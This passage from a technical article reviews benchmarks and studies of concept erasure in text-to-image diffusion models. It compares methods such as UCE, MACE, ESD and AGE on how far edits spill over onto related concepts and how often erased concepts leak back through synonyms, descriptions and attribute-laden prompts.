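On the project's web page, Bui and colleagues compare concepts to nodes of a spiderweb. Replacing one concept with another pulls two nodes together, and the farther apart they were, the more the whole web moves. The linear calculation is partly consistent with this, because a more distant replacement makes the full shift larger but leaves a neighbor's fraction of the edit unchanged.

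A later experiment, by a different group from the one behind double projections, gives similar results with a wider range of targets. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) erased ten concepts, including "cat", "Pikachu", "Eiffel Tower" and "knife". They changed only the replacement, not the method or its settings. Replacements that overlapped with the target erased the least and did less damage. Distant, unrelated replacements erased more, but did the most damage to both the target's neighbors and a broad pool of other concepts.

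The best balance came from what Zhang and colleagues call sibling exclusive concepts. These belong to the same category as the target but have incompatible defining features, as two breeds of dog do. One sibling they use for "nudity" is "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves". Erasure beyond a threshold doesn't raise the score used for this ranking, so an owner who needs the most complete removal possible might rank the replacements differently.

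The choice of replacement also matters more for some targets than for others. Zhang and colleagues copied cross-attention layers from an edited model into the original, one at a time, to see which of them removed the target. For "corgi", a few layers produced most of the erasure, which was fairly consistent across replacements. For "dog", a broader concept, the effect was spread over more layers and depended more on the replacement. The same correlation appeared within their samples of about 100 objects, 100 celebrities and 100 artists.

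### Searching for a replacement during training

Picking a close relative by hand is slow if the list of concepts to erase is long. Bui and colleagues' method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for one while it trains. It solves a minimax problem, in which one part of the procedure tries to raise a quantity and the other tries to lower it. With λ as a weight, the quantity is:

‖ε′(e) − ε(r)‖² + λ‖ε′(r) − ε(r)‖²

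At each step, AGE first adjusts the replacement r to increase this sum. The first term grows when the output for r differs from what the erased prompt currently produces, which should rule out synonyms. The second grows when the edit has changed the output for r, which should favor closely related concepts because edits mostly affect those. AGE then adjusts the network's weights to decrease the sum, which moves the erased prompt's output toward r's and repairs the damage to r. The replacement can be a blend of several terms, chosen from the 100 vocabulary terms whose text embeddings are most similar to the target's.

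Bui and colleagues tested AGE on ten easily recognized ImageNet classes, erasing five at a time and keeping the other five. AGE reduced detection of the erased classes to 4.3%, while detection of the kept classes fell only from 97.6% to 95.6%. With the best competing method, the same team's earlier AP (Adversarial Preservation), detection of the kept classes was 79.9%. UCE erased its targets completely but reduced detection of the kept classes to 49.5%.

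UCE's poor result is largely due to its protected list. Bui's slides include a version of UCE that was given the five classes to keep. It still erased the targets completely, and it kept 96.0% of the others, as good as AGE by this measure. AGE was still ahead when only the classifier's single best guess counted, at 73.6% against 62.1%. AGE's advantage is therefore largest when the developer can't list in advance what to protect.

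The developer still influences the radius, because someone has to supply the vocabulary for the search. In one comparison, AGE erased the targets in 93.5% of images when the vocabulary was the ImageNet class names, but in only 41.8% when it was a list of similar objects written by ChatGPT. For "church", the ChatGPT list led the search to "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", which are too similar to a church for the replacement to hide much. The kept classes did slightly better with the ChatGPT list, at 96.5% against 94.4%.

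The replacement can also affect which parts of a broad concept survive. When AGE erased "nudity", its search found replacement terms such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". The edited model generated fewer of the most sensitive body parts than models edited with rival methods, but more bare feet. Bui and colleagues attribute this to the replacements, which correlate more with feet than with the other parts.

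Erasing many concepts at once is harder. In a test that erased all 25 NetFive concepts together and checked 75 others, AGE with the ImageNet vocabulary kept 91.8% of the others but still produced the erased concepts in 34.4% of images. ESD, an older fine-tuning method, left 21.7% of the erased concepts and kept 72.1% of the others. UCE erased all 25 concepts and almost all of the others.

### What spillover reveals about leaks

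NetFive measures damage to things that the owner wants to keep, and it is not a reliable measure of whether an edit reaches paraphrases. An edit to "English springer" that reaches the Clumber spaniel should also reach "springer spaniel", but a replacement chosen to spare the Clumber spaniel could spare "springer spaniel" too.

In an appendix to the study, Bui and colleagues test this with synonyms for the ten classes, such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck" and "petrol pump" for "gas pump". They kept only synonyms that led the unedited model to produce the right class in more than half the images. The table gives the share of images for which the class was still among the classifier's top five guesses. CA (Concept Ablation) is another fine-tuning method, and MACE combines closed-form edits with small trained add-ons for each concept.

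| Method | Erased names | Synonyms of erased names | Kept names | Synonyms of kept names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 97.6% | 92.5% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| UCE | 0% | 0.8% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| MACE | 2.4% | 15.3% | 72.8% | 73.3% |
| ESD | 11.1% | 18.4% | 56.1% | 62.8% |
| CA | 3.2% | 32.6% | 66.5% | 80.3% |
| AGE | 4.3% | 37.7% | 95.6% | 90.0% |

AGE is the best of these methods at keeping harmless classes and the worst at blocking synonyms. Its residual rate is 4% for the erased names and 41% for their synonyms. AGE and MACE would appear about equally effective in a test that used only the names, but AGE lets through more than twice as many synonyms as MACE does.

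Some synonyms are questionable. The list for "English springer" includes the Welsh springer spaniel and the English cocker spaniel, which are different breeds, so a correct picture of one could count as a leak when the classifier has five guesses. AGE still leaks when the classifier has one guess, with a rate on synonyms of 21.2%, against 58.5% for the unedited model, for a residual rate of 36%. The test is also fairly easy in one respect, because many synonyms share a word with the erased name and none describes the object without naming it.

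AGE's objective may cause the leak, because its second term protects the replacement, which is usually a close relative of the target. When "monastery" replaces "church", preserving "monastery" could also help preserve "cathedral", just as protecting "lynx" can shield "kitten" in the linear case. Bui and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Replacing the target with a closely related concept can reduce leaks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on nine objects, replacing the target with the empty prompt left it recognizable in 45.9% of images prompted with its name and 49.5% of those prompted with synonyms. Using a sibling as the replacement, with other siblings on the protected list, cut these to 0.5% and 7.6%. These edits used *SPEED*, a closed-form method. The empty prompt barely worked even on the names, so much of the gain on synonyms probably came from making the edit work in the first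 place. Recognition of neighboring concepts hardly differed, at 91.4% with the empty prompt and 92.5% with the sibling.

### Similar things and things that come in pairs

Amara and colleagues, whose "cat" edit failed to erase kittens but damaged lynxes, measured both leaks and spillover on a larger scale. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has more than 100 concepts, with at least ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt. They use CLIP to check whether each image matches its prompt. Besides similar objects and artists, the benchmark includes pairs that people mention together, such as "sun and moon", where erasing one should leave the other intact.

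The first three columns are averages over ten erased objects, and the last is an average over ten pairs. The Receler method trains small add-ons against prompts designed to defeat them.

| Method | Erased name | Paraphrases | Similar objects to keep | Other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 70.6% |
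| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 57.5% |

After erasure with any of the methods, paraphrases still produce the concept more often than its name does. UCE lets the most paraphrases through and does the least damage to similar objects, but the two failures don't have to trade off exactly. The other four methods do almost the same damage as each other, yet the share of paraphrases that still work ranges from 20% to about 50%. An owner therefore can't estimate one failure from the other and has to measure both.

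UCE's conservative erasure here looks inconsistent with its results in Bui and colleagues' tests, where it erased every target concept but preserved little else. The main difference is probably that Amara and colleagues erased one concept at a time, while Bui and colleagues erased five or 25 together.

The pairs show damage that NetFive wasn't designed to find, because it chose relatives only by what a classifier confuses. The sun and the moon, for example, are associated in language as well as in pictures. Artists fared worse than objects. For artists with styles similar to the erased one, the rate fell from 69.0% in the unedited model to 27.4% with AdvUnlearn and 22.8% with Receler. In one example, erasing Degas visibly changed the style of pictures meant to resemble Mary Cassatt's.

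Detection rates also don't measure the loss of quality in pictures that are still recognizable. After edits that erased "cat", an automatic score for freedom from visual defects fell from 87.7 to between 72 and 75. Amara and colleagues showed eleven people pairs of images of concepts that should have survived, one from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE. The participants tended to prefer the original model's images for their quality and lack of distortions.

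Some of this damage may come from using the empty prompt as the replacement, which was among the more harmful choices in Bui and colleagues' comparison. Amara and colleagues also tried replacing Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat with "Internet meme", and neighbors were still distorted. But both replacements are general categories, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a closely related concept would have done better.

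When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added "tiger", "panther" and other similar animals to the protected list one after another, pictures of those animals improved but cats gradually reappeared. They show this with sample images and give no rates, but it fits the linear calculation. Erasing a concept together with its paraphrases worked better. It removed the concept more thoroughly and left similar concepts with fewer defects, for an average score of 78.3, compared with 71.9 when they erased the concept alone. Erasing it together with unrelated concepts didn't help, with a score of 71.4.

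## From "car" to "red car": subclasses and compositions

Most image prompts contain more than a bare name, such as "a red car" or "a small wooden chair". Others name a subclass, such as "pizza", without mentioning the category "food". No owner can list every such phrase, so an edit has to work on many phrases that weren't used to make it. Saha and colleagues published a benchmark called SEE (Side Effect Evaluation) in August 2025 to test how well edits do this.

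The prompts describe 79 everyday objects from MS-COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, grouped into 11 superclasses such as "vehicle", "animal" and "furniture". Each prompt names one object and up to three attributes: size (small, medium or large), color (red, green or blue) and material (wooden, rubber or metallic). Each attribute has three values or can be absent, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all, from "an image of a car" to "an image of a small red wooden car".

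Saha and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with UCE, RECE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn and SPM, which adds very small trained adapters to the network. They generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 per model. They used CLIP to pick the best-fitting label for each image, and three visual question-answering models (Qwen2.5-VL, BLIP and Florence-2) to answer questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Results from the four evaluation models usually agree to within a few percentage points, so the figures below are from CLIP unless they cover all four.

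### How an edit fades with distance

SEE measures distance from the erased concept by CLIP similarity and by the number of changes to the object and its attributes. "Blue bus" is one change from "blue car", "large bus" is two and "large red bus" is three. (Saha and colleagues also put "large red metal bus" at three, but by the same counting it should be four.)

When the target is "car", the erase set contains "car" and its 63 variants, and the preserve set contains every other object and its variants. Both measures gave the same pattern. In the erase set, the target came back more often as prompts got farther from the bare name. In the preserve set, the damage was worst for concepts close to the target. Both results fit a single effect that weakens with distance, becoming too weak to erase the farthest variants but remaining strong enough to harm the nearest concepts outside the erase set.

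| Method | Erase-set prompts that still show the target | Preserve-set prompts that still show their object |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |

Across all four judges, the target still appears for about 23% to 35% of erase-set prompts, and preserved objects appear for about 53% to 68% of their prompts. Results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which cover four of the methods, differ from these by about one percentage point.

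Testing only the erased name would have made the edits look more effective. After four of the methods erased "cup", the prompt "cup" produced a cup in only 8% to 10% of images, while the rate for "wine glass" fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. In the sample images, a model with "bird" erased doesn't draw a bird when asked for one but still draws a red bird when asked for that, and a model with "refrigerator" erased still draws a large red metallic refrigerator.

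Adjectives in the erased phrase can cause spillover too. After an edit that erased "red car", a request for a red bus produced a white bus, and after "blue couch" was erased, the models could no longer produce blue chairs. The linear calculation predicts something like this. The embedding of "red car" points partly in the direction of "red", so the edit also partly affects other red things.

An owner can't set a usable radius here by counting changes. "Bus" is one change from "car", and "small red wooden car" is three. A radius of three would cover every variant of "car", but also buses, small red buses and any other object with up to two attributes.

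The text encoder probably contributes to the leaks. Because it mixes in information from the surrounding words, each added adjective presumably moves the vector for "car" farther from the one the edit was designed for. If this weakens the edit even slightly, the effect on the image may be large. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) blended the weights of an original and an edited model in different proportions. For many concepts, the images hardly changed until the edited model's share passed a critical point, where the concept abruptly disappeared. A prompt that receives only half the effect of an edit may therefore still produce a normal car.

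Lee and colleagues found separate evidence for the spillover curve when they erased the style "Abstractionism". Other styles survived less well the more similar their text embeddings were to that of the erased style. The keys and values of similar styles also changed more, as the linear calculation would predict.

### What the averages conceal

SEE's average leak rate depends heavily on its mix of prompts. Of the 64 prompts for each object, 54 have two or three attributes. Since leaks are more common in prompts with more attributes, the average probably overstates the leak rate for shorter requests such as "a red car". Some of the prompts also describe things users are unlikely to request, such as a small blue rubber broccoli.

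The objects also differ in how often the unedited model produces them. Saha and colleagues list forks, beds and toasters as the easiest to erase, and cars, couches and teddy bears as the hardest. After UCE, the target appeared for 9.5% of the fork prompts and 34.5% of the car prompts. But the unedited model produced a recognizable fork only 37.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for cars. Divided by these original rates, the UCE rates are 25% for forks and 36% for cars, so most of the apparent difference is due to the original model often failing to produce forks. With SPM the corresponding figures are 57% and 85%, which suggests that cars are harder to remove.

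If the averages for preserved objects cover the whole preserve set, as Saha and colleagues define it, the edits must have harmed many objects in unrelated categories. An edit that completely destroyed the rest of the target's superclass, which is at most nine objects, and left everything else alone would lower the average over all 78 preserved objects by about 11 points. The measured falls are 25 to 39 points. In one of the paper's examples, erasing "large bed" prevents the models from drawing a red clock.

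This conflicts with the NetFive results, in which most distant concepts survived, and with Amara and colleagues' finding that UCE barely reduced recognition even of similar objects. Prompts with several attributes may leave the model less room for error, as with the poorly drawn bell cotes, but Saha and colleagues don't break down the losses in a way that would test this.

Saha and colleagues also chose attributes that automatic judges can recognize, and they note that their concepts are limited to objects and categories of objects. SEE specifies objects further only with adjectives, so its prompts for "cat" include a small red wooden cat but no Siamese, and its prompts for "car" include no convertible. Saha and colleagues describe the study as limited to closed-form methods, but the main tables include ESD and AdvUnlearn, which use fine-tuning. The sample images and the appendix cover only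 the other four methods.

### Erasing a whole category

In another test, Saha and colleagues erased a superclass by name and then asked for its members, with and without attributes. For example, after erasing "vehicle", they requested cars, red cars and large trucks, and had the judges look for a vehicle. The table gives the range across the six methods, and the residual rates are calculated from these figures.

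| Erased superclass | Unedited | After the edits | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor | 91.0% | 88.9–93.3% | 98–102% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% | 97–102% |
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% | 96–100% |
| Appliance | 91.0% | 87.8–91.0% | 96–100% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% | 93–99% |
| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% | 92–100% |
| Sports | 88.3% | 81.0–84.8% | 92–96% |
| Electronic | 86.0% | 78.6–81.2% | 91–94% |
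| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% | 82–89% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% | 67–72% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% | 62–70% |

In eight of the eleven superclasses, the edits removed less than a tenth of what the original model produced. In eight of the 66 combinations of method and superclass, the edited model scored slightly higher than the original. In the sample images, though, the edits do work when the prompt names the category itself. The prompt "an image of food" no longer produces food, but "an image of a large pizza" still produces a pizza.

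Whether this is a failure depends on the intended scope. If the model's owner wants no vehicles in any picture, the edit is nearly useless because it still lets cars through. If the owner only wants to change what the model draws for the vague prompt "a vehicle", cars are outside the scope and the edit has worked with very little spillover. Saha and colleagues follow the first reading by putting everything below a concept in the tree into its erase set. That seems right for "vehicle" and "food", since someone who blocks a category usually objects to its members.

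It is less convincing for some of the other superclasses. "Indoor" contains books, teddy bears and toothbrushes, and "furniture" includes toilets and potted plants. Hardly anyone would expect erasing "indoor" to remove teddy bears. Some of the prompts also aren't normal English, such as "an image of a sports" and "an image of an electronic".

The names also affect the judging. "Kitchen" is a place, and CLIP is used to test whether a picture of a fork matches that label better than the other ten. An edit could lower the score by removing kitchen backgrounds while leaving the forks intact. This might explain why "kitchen" and "indoor" appear to be the most successful edits in the table, though Saha and colleagues don't report separate results for objects and backgrounds.

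The scope of an erasure also depends on direction within a hierarchy. Erasing "vehicle" may include erasing cars, but erasing "car" shouldn't remove every vehicle. Symmetric measures such as cosine similarity can't capture this difference. Scope and direction are also unclear for concepts that don't form a hierarchy. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) raises the question of whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's, and whether the same should hold in reverse.

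Zhang and colleagues' comparison of "dog" and "corgi" in *SELECT* suggested that broad concepts may also be harder to erase for reasons inside the model. A simpler reason is that a model can learn to draw cars from captions that contain "car" but not "vehicle". An edit to "vehicle" then affects cars only to the extent that the two words' embeddings overlap.

An alternative is to state the scope explicitly. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou et al., 2026) looks up the words of each prompt in WordNet, a lexical database that records which concepts are subtypes of others. WordNet lists poodles as mammals, so if the target is "mammal" and the prompt mentions a poodle, the method subtracts a "poodle" direction from the prompt's embedding before the image network receives it. A separate rule checks whole compounds,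 so that a baseball bat doesn't count as a mammal.

With Dai and colleagues' method, members of the erased category appeared in 10.0% of cases on average across SEE's superclasses, compared with 81% to 84% for the six methods above. The older method they built on, which lacks the lookup, reached 29.5%. The new method's highest rates were for "indoor" (25.5%) and "kitchen" (19.0%), the same two superclasses where the weight edits had seemed most successful. Dai and colleagues attribute these rates to their cautious rule for compound nouns.

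Adding the lookup alone made preservation worse. Preserved objects appeared for 21.4% of their prompts, down from 31.2% with the older method. A further step, which adjusts the embedding early in image generation, brought this back to 30.0%. Dai and colleagues caution that these figures aren't comparable with those of the six weight edits, because the preserve set was constructed differently. A method that loses most of what it should keep might also lose subclasses through general damage, so the 10.0% may not be entirely due to better targeting. Anyone who has the weights can also leave the method out, as they can with a filter.

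WordNet doesn't resolve every question of scope. Dai and colleagues point out that if the target is "rose", a request for "a flower" may still produce a rose, but blocking "flower" would also affect tulips. SEE tests only prompts more specific than the erased concept, so it doesn't measure leaks from broader ones.

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) describes a method that takes a list of concepts to erase, such as the actors Aaron Paul and Doris Day, and groups them under a shared parent such as "person". The owner has to supply the list, but the edit doesn't rely on the parent's name to reach its members.

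### Adjectives that attach to something else

An edit can also damage an object because the prompt mentions it alongside the target. Saha and colleagues erased "couch" and asked for "a blue couch and a potted plant". The picture had no couch but two blue potted plants. They call this attribute leakage. It counts here as spillover because the potted plant is outside the intended scope.

Each test prompt described the erased object with an attribute and a second object without one. The attribute appeared on the second object in 35.0% of cases with the original model, and in 52.1% (UCE) to 61.1% (SPM) of cases after the edits.

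Saha and colleagues' cross-attention maps suggest how this happens. In "a wooden bench and a bird", the word "wooden" originally influences the part of the picture with the bench. After the edit removes the bench, "wooden" is still in the prompt, but it now influences the bird, which comes out wooden. The original model might do something similar with any adjective whose noun is missing, but the study has no control for this, so we can't tell how much of the increase is specific to these edits.

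For four of the methods, they also report the rates by type of attribute.

| Attribute | Unedited | UCE | RECE | MACE | SPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 55.3% | 66.5% | 76.0% | 71.3% | 73.2% |
| Color | 20.4% | 50.1% | 45.5% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Material | 30.2% | 39.8% | 50.2% | 55.9% | 60.3% |

The edits disturbed color more than size, raising the rate of errors in the second object by 25 to 30 points for color and 11 to 21 points for size. Saha and colleagues conclude that size leaks the most, which is true of the final rates, but the original model already gave the second object the wrong size in more than half of cases, perhaps because it is hard to judge when a donut in a picture counts as large.

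No measure of distance between "couch" and "potted plant" would predict this damage, and neighbor tests that request one object at a time would miss it. An owner has to test prompts that combine the target with things the model should still draw.

Dai and colleagues' method lowered the rate from the older method's 82.2% to 38.3%, close to the original model's 35.0%. Most of the improvement came from the lookup, which alone lowered the rate to 42.4%. The step designed to keep adjectives with their nouns lowered it only to 72.0% by itself.

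### Erasing the variants one after another

If an edit to "couch" doesn't cover "red couch" and "large couch", the owner could erase those too. Saha and colleagues tried erasing all 63 variants of an object, either in a single edit or one after another. Erasing them one after another worked much better. After the single edit, the models edited with each of the four methods shown still drew couches and teddy bears, or things much like them. After the sequential edits, none drew a teddy bear, though the RECE and MACE models still drew something like a couch.

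For this result, they report only how often the target appears and give no figures for preserved concepts. That is a serious omission, because *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* describes preserved concepts collapsing after sequences of 100 UCE or RECE edits.

Lee and colleagues compared erasing concepts in sequence with erasing them together, using Concept Ablation and a newer fine-tuning method. They erased 12 styles or 12 objects and measured how well the model could still draw others. When they erased the concepts in sequence, the targets stayed erased, but the model rapidly lost the ability to draw the others and by the end failed to produce meaningful images. Erasing the concepts together from the original weights preserved much more. The weights moved farther from their original values with each edit in the sequence, but hardly any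 farther as they added concepts to a joint edit. The difference remained when they gave both strategies about the same number of training steps.

This suggests a less encouraging explanation for Saha and colleagues' result. Erasing 63 variants in sequence may remove couches more thoroughly because it changes the model more. Lee and colleagues also found that edits with the same replacement change the weights in very similar ways, even when their targets differ. If all the variants of "couch" share a replacement, each edit may push the weights further in much the same direction.

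Lee and colleagues erased different concepts, while Saha and colleagues erased variants of one, so the severity of the damage may differ. One remedy Lee and colleagues tested removes from each update the part that would affect a list of similar concepts, much as the exact linear edit does with its protected inputs. This remedy best preserved other concepts of the same type as the target. An owner who erases variants one after another could use such a list, but would have to leave "red couch" off it while erasing "couch".

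## Synonyms and descriptions that never use the name

A request for "a small red couch" contains the edited word, "couch", but requests for "a sofa" or "a long padded seat with cushions and armrests" don't. If the edit mainly changes how the model handles that one word, requests that avoid it may get around the edit.

MACE's developers ran an early test of synonyms in 2024. They erased each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, and tried three synonyms per class, such as "canine", "pooch" and "hound" for "dog". Across six of the classes (deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), the edited models drew the erased class in an average of 9.5% of images for its name and 10.3% for its synonyms. The unedited model drew the right class in 99.3% of images for the names but only 77.5% for the synonyms, so the raw figures understate the difference. Dividing by these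 base rates gives residual rates of 10% for the names and 13% for the synonyms. The difference is larger for "horse", at 5% for the name and 17% for "equine", "steed" and "mount".

Three synonyms per class is a small sample, and they are all one-word substitutes. Wei and colleagues test prompts much further from the name. Their benchmark, EMMA, covers 206 concepts: the 79 everyday objects that SEE also uses, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content. For most concepts, the prompts include the bare name, the name with a prefix attached ("cutecat"), ten synonyms or nicknames, five one-sentence descriptions and five longer ones.

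ChatGPT wrote the synonyms and descriptions. To check that people would understand the descriptions, Wei and colleagues showed 94 of them to four native English speakers, who chose the concept from five options, two of them visually similar to the right answer. They were right every time for objects, so the object descriptions clearly belong in the intended scope. (Choosing from five options is easier than naming the object unaided, and nobody checked the synonyms in this way.)

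### What the scores leave out

Wei and colleagues made 30 images per prompt and used a classifier to look for the erased object. The erasing score is the percentage of images in which the classifier doesn't find the object. The table gives the average scores for the 79 objects with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Name | Prefix | Synonyms | Short descriptions | Long descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
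| Unedited | 5.7 | 23.9 | 40.9 | 29.3 | 23.2 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 97.8 | 90.5 | 76.4 | 70.5 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 86.8 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 73.8 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| CA | 16.5 | 26.9 | 40.6 | 25.7 | 21.2 |

The unedited model scores 40.9 on synonyms because it often fails to draw the object when given one, so the edited models' scores need correcting for the base rate. In terms of erasing scores, the residual rate is:

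residual rate = (100 − edited score) / (100 − unedited score)

For MACE on long descriptions, this is (100 − 70.5) / (100 − 23.2) = 29.5 / 76.8, or about 38%.

| Method | Name | Prefix | Synonyms | Short descriptions | Long descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 1.5% | 3% | 16% | 33% | 38% |
| UCE | 18% | 17% | 34% | 31% | 34% |
| ESD | 11% | 12% | 30% | 46% | 50% |
| CA | 89% | 96% | 101% | 105% | 103% |

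MACE's residual rate is about ten times as high on synonyms as on names, though its scores on the two look close. UCE's residual rate nearly doubles from names to synonyms, while its score falls by only 2.5 points. CA barely works on objects even when the prompt names them, so its results are weak evidence about paraphrases. The same is true of FMN (Forget-Me-Not), which is meant to suppress the network's attention to the erased word. Wei and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and its residual rates were all slightly above 100%.

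MACE is the best method for names, where it leads UCE by 17 points, and it leads by 18 points on synonyms. But it trails UCE by two points on short descriptions and four on long ones. Those two gaps are small, and Wei and colleagues give no margins of error, so the methods may be equally good on descriptions. Even so, an owner who compared them by name alone would expect a large advantage that disappears when users describe the object instead.

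This also helps to reconcile EMMA with EraseBench, in which UCE let more paraphrases through than any other method. Wei and colleagues point out that EraseBench's paraphrases are only a few words long. On EMMA's synonyms, MACE, ESD and UCE rank in the same order as in EraseBench. UCE does comparatively well only when the prompt is a full description.

UCE's weakness on names may be partly due to the word it used as a replacement. Wei and colleagues followed each method's original settings, replacing "cat" with "animal" for UCE, "sky" for MACE and a blank for ESD. A picture of "an animal" can easily show a cat, so even a perfect edit would leave some cats. Because each method used a different replacement, EMMA's results don't separate the effect of the replacement from that of the method.

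MACE probably works well on names because of a step that doesn't help much with descriptions. When MACE's developers replaced the embedding of "cat" in "cat on the beach" with a neutral one, the attention maps for the remaining words still outlined a cat, because the text encoder had already mixed information about the cat into their embeddings. MACE therefore also edits how the model responds to the words around the name. A description contains no name whose information could spread this way. Its words suggest a cat only in combination, and the edit was not fitted to that combination.

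Still, UCE and MACE removed roughly two-thirds of the objects from images generated with prompts that never name them. The edits reach beyond the word, perhaps because a description's embedding points partly in the same direction as the name's. But classifier errors could explain some of this apparent reach.

Wei and colleagues tested the classifier on four concepts by hand-labelling every object in a sample of images. They divided the number of labels that the person and the classifier agreed on by the number that either gave. The result was 0.97 for the unedited model and between 0.65 and 0.70 for MACE, UCE and ESD.

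This result may be less alarming than it looks, because the measure counts every object in the picture. In the paper's example, the picture contains a person, a handbag and the supposedly erased backpack. The classifier finds all three but also reports a suitcase, so it scores 0.75 despite being right about the backpack. The edited models' images also came from a mixture of direct and indirect prompts, while the unedited model's images came only from direct ones. We can't tell from this check how often the classifier misses the erased object, or whether the true residual rates are higher or lower.

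### Celebrities, styles, logos and unsafe content

Outside the object domain, the raw scores are even less informative. On long descriptions of celebrities, the unedited model already scores 92.5 because it almost never draws the right person, even when the description details their career and appearance. That left little for MACE to erase, so its score of 97.6 mostly reflects the model's existing failure to draw these people.

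The next table compares residual rates for names and long descriptions in all five domains. The second column gives the share of long descriptions for which the unedited model produces the concept.

| Domain | Unedited, long descriptions | MACE, name → long | UCE, name → long | ESD, name → long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 76.8% | 1% → 38% | 18% → 34% | 11% → 50% |
| Celebrities | 7.5% | 3% → 32% | 0.3% → 4% | 4% → 28% |
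| Artists' styles | 10.9% | 5% → 63% | 7% → 55% | 3% → 41% |
| Logos | 15.8% | 24% → 66% | 15% → 73% | 23% → 68% |
| Unsafe content | 39.4% | 35% → 88% | 71% → 85% | 37% → 74% |

For styles, all three methods score above 93 on long descriptions, yet they leave between 41% and 63% of what the unedited model would produce. ESD leaves the least, but this may reflect general damage to the model. After ESD erased one style, other randomly chosen styles were recognizable in 31.3% of images, down from 67.5%.

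The edits are least effective against descriptions of unsafe content, but these are also the descriptions for which it is hardest to tell whether they fall within the intended scope. Wei and colleagues asked ChatGPT to keep the descriptions indirect and to make the longer ones "fully safe". People identified the concept from 79% of the short descriptions and 89% of the long ones. If a mild description of conflict produces a violent picture, an owner who wants no violence would count that as a leak, but might not want to block every such description. This domain also has only seven concepts.

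The celebrity figures are also shaky because the methods' image-generation code probably differs in ways unrelated to the edit. Celebrities who should have been unaffected were recognizable in 78.7% of the unedited model's images and 89.9% of MACE's, but erasing one person shouldn't make others easier to recognize. With a base rate of only 7.5%, a small difference of this kind could change the residual rate considerably. The object figures show no sign of this problem, since no edited model preserved other concepts better than the original.

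A low base rate can help a model's owner. If the model rarely draws a celebrity from a description, few users will get a picture of that person this way, regardless of the edit. But this protection comes from the model's limited ability, so the owner can't rely on it when applying the same edit to a more capable generator.

### What happens to similar objects

An edit might block more synonyms only because it damages everything near the name. To check for this, Wei and colleagues tested 15 random objects for each erased object, along with the five most similar ones according to ChatGPT. The unedited model drew both groups about equally well, at 94.4% and 94.5%.

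After MACE erased an object, random objects were recognizable in 91.6% of images and objects similar to the erased one in 79.4%. The corresponding figures were 93.4% and 86.0% for UCE, and 87.8% and 74.6% for ESD. For example, models often failed to draw a motorbike after an edit that erased "bicycle".

MACE does more damage to similar objects than UCE and blocks more synonyms, which is consistent with a wider radius. But it doesn't block more descriptions than UCE. Of the three methods, ESD does the most damage to similar objects and blocks the fewest descriptions.

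An edit can cause spillover even when it fails on its target. FMN left the objects it was meant to erase as common as before, but recognition of random objects fell from 92.9% to 75.0%.

EMMA also tests for a less obvious spillover onto prompts about people. In the original model, images for prompts such as "a person walking down a street" are slightly more similar to those for "a man" than to those for "a woman", by 0.005 in CLIP similarity. The difference rose to 0.014 after ESD erased everyday objects, and it also rose in the other four domains. Wei and colleagues conclude that ESD increases ethnic bias too, but by the same measure the differences between White people and Black or Asian people either fell or stayed the same.

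### Training on more contexts

An obvious response to leaks is to train the edit on more than the bare name. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) add varied contexts to existing methods. To erase Henry Cavill, they use about 20 sets of prompts such as "a photo of Henry Cavill smiling", rather than his name alone. They pair the contexts so that the model learns to remove the actor and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

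They erased ten celebrities at once and tested new sentences of increasing complexity. The most complex asked for a photo of Henry Cavill jogging across a bridge at dawn beside a man in a campaign T-shirt. A vision-language model rated how closely each image resembled the named person, from 0 to 100%. The table compares the usual version of each method with the version trained on varied contexts. AP is Bui and colleagues' earlier method, and ACE is another fine-tuning method.

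| Method | Resemblance to erased celebrities, usual → varied | Resemblance to kept celebrities, usual → varied |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8% → 5.5% | 31.7% → 46.2% |
| AP | 13.6% → 6.1% | 15.0% → 51.2% |
| AGE | 18.8% → 12.6% | 7.0% → 12.6% |
| ACE | 29.5% → 13.5% | 76.7% → 75.1% |
| UCE | 4.5% → 2.8% | 31.4% → 24.4% |

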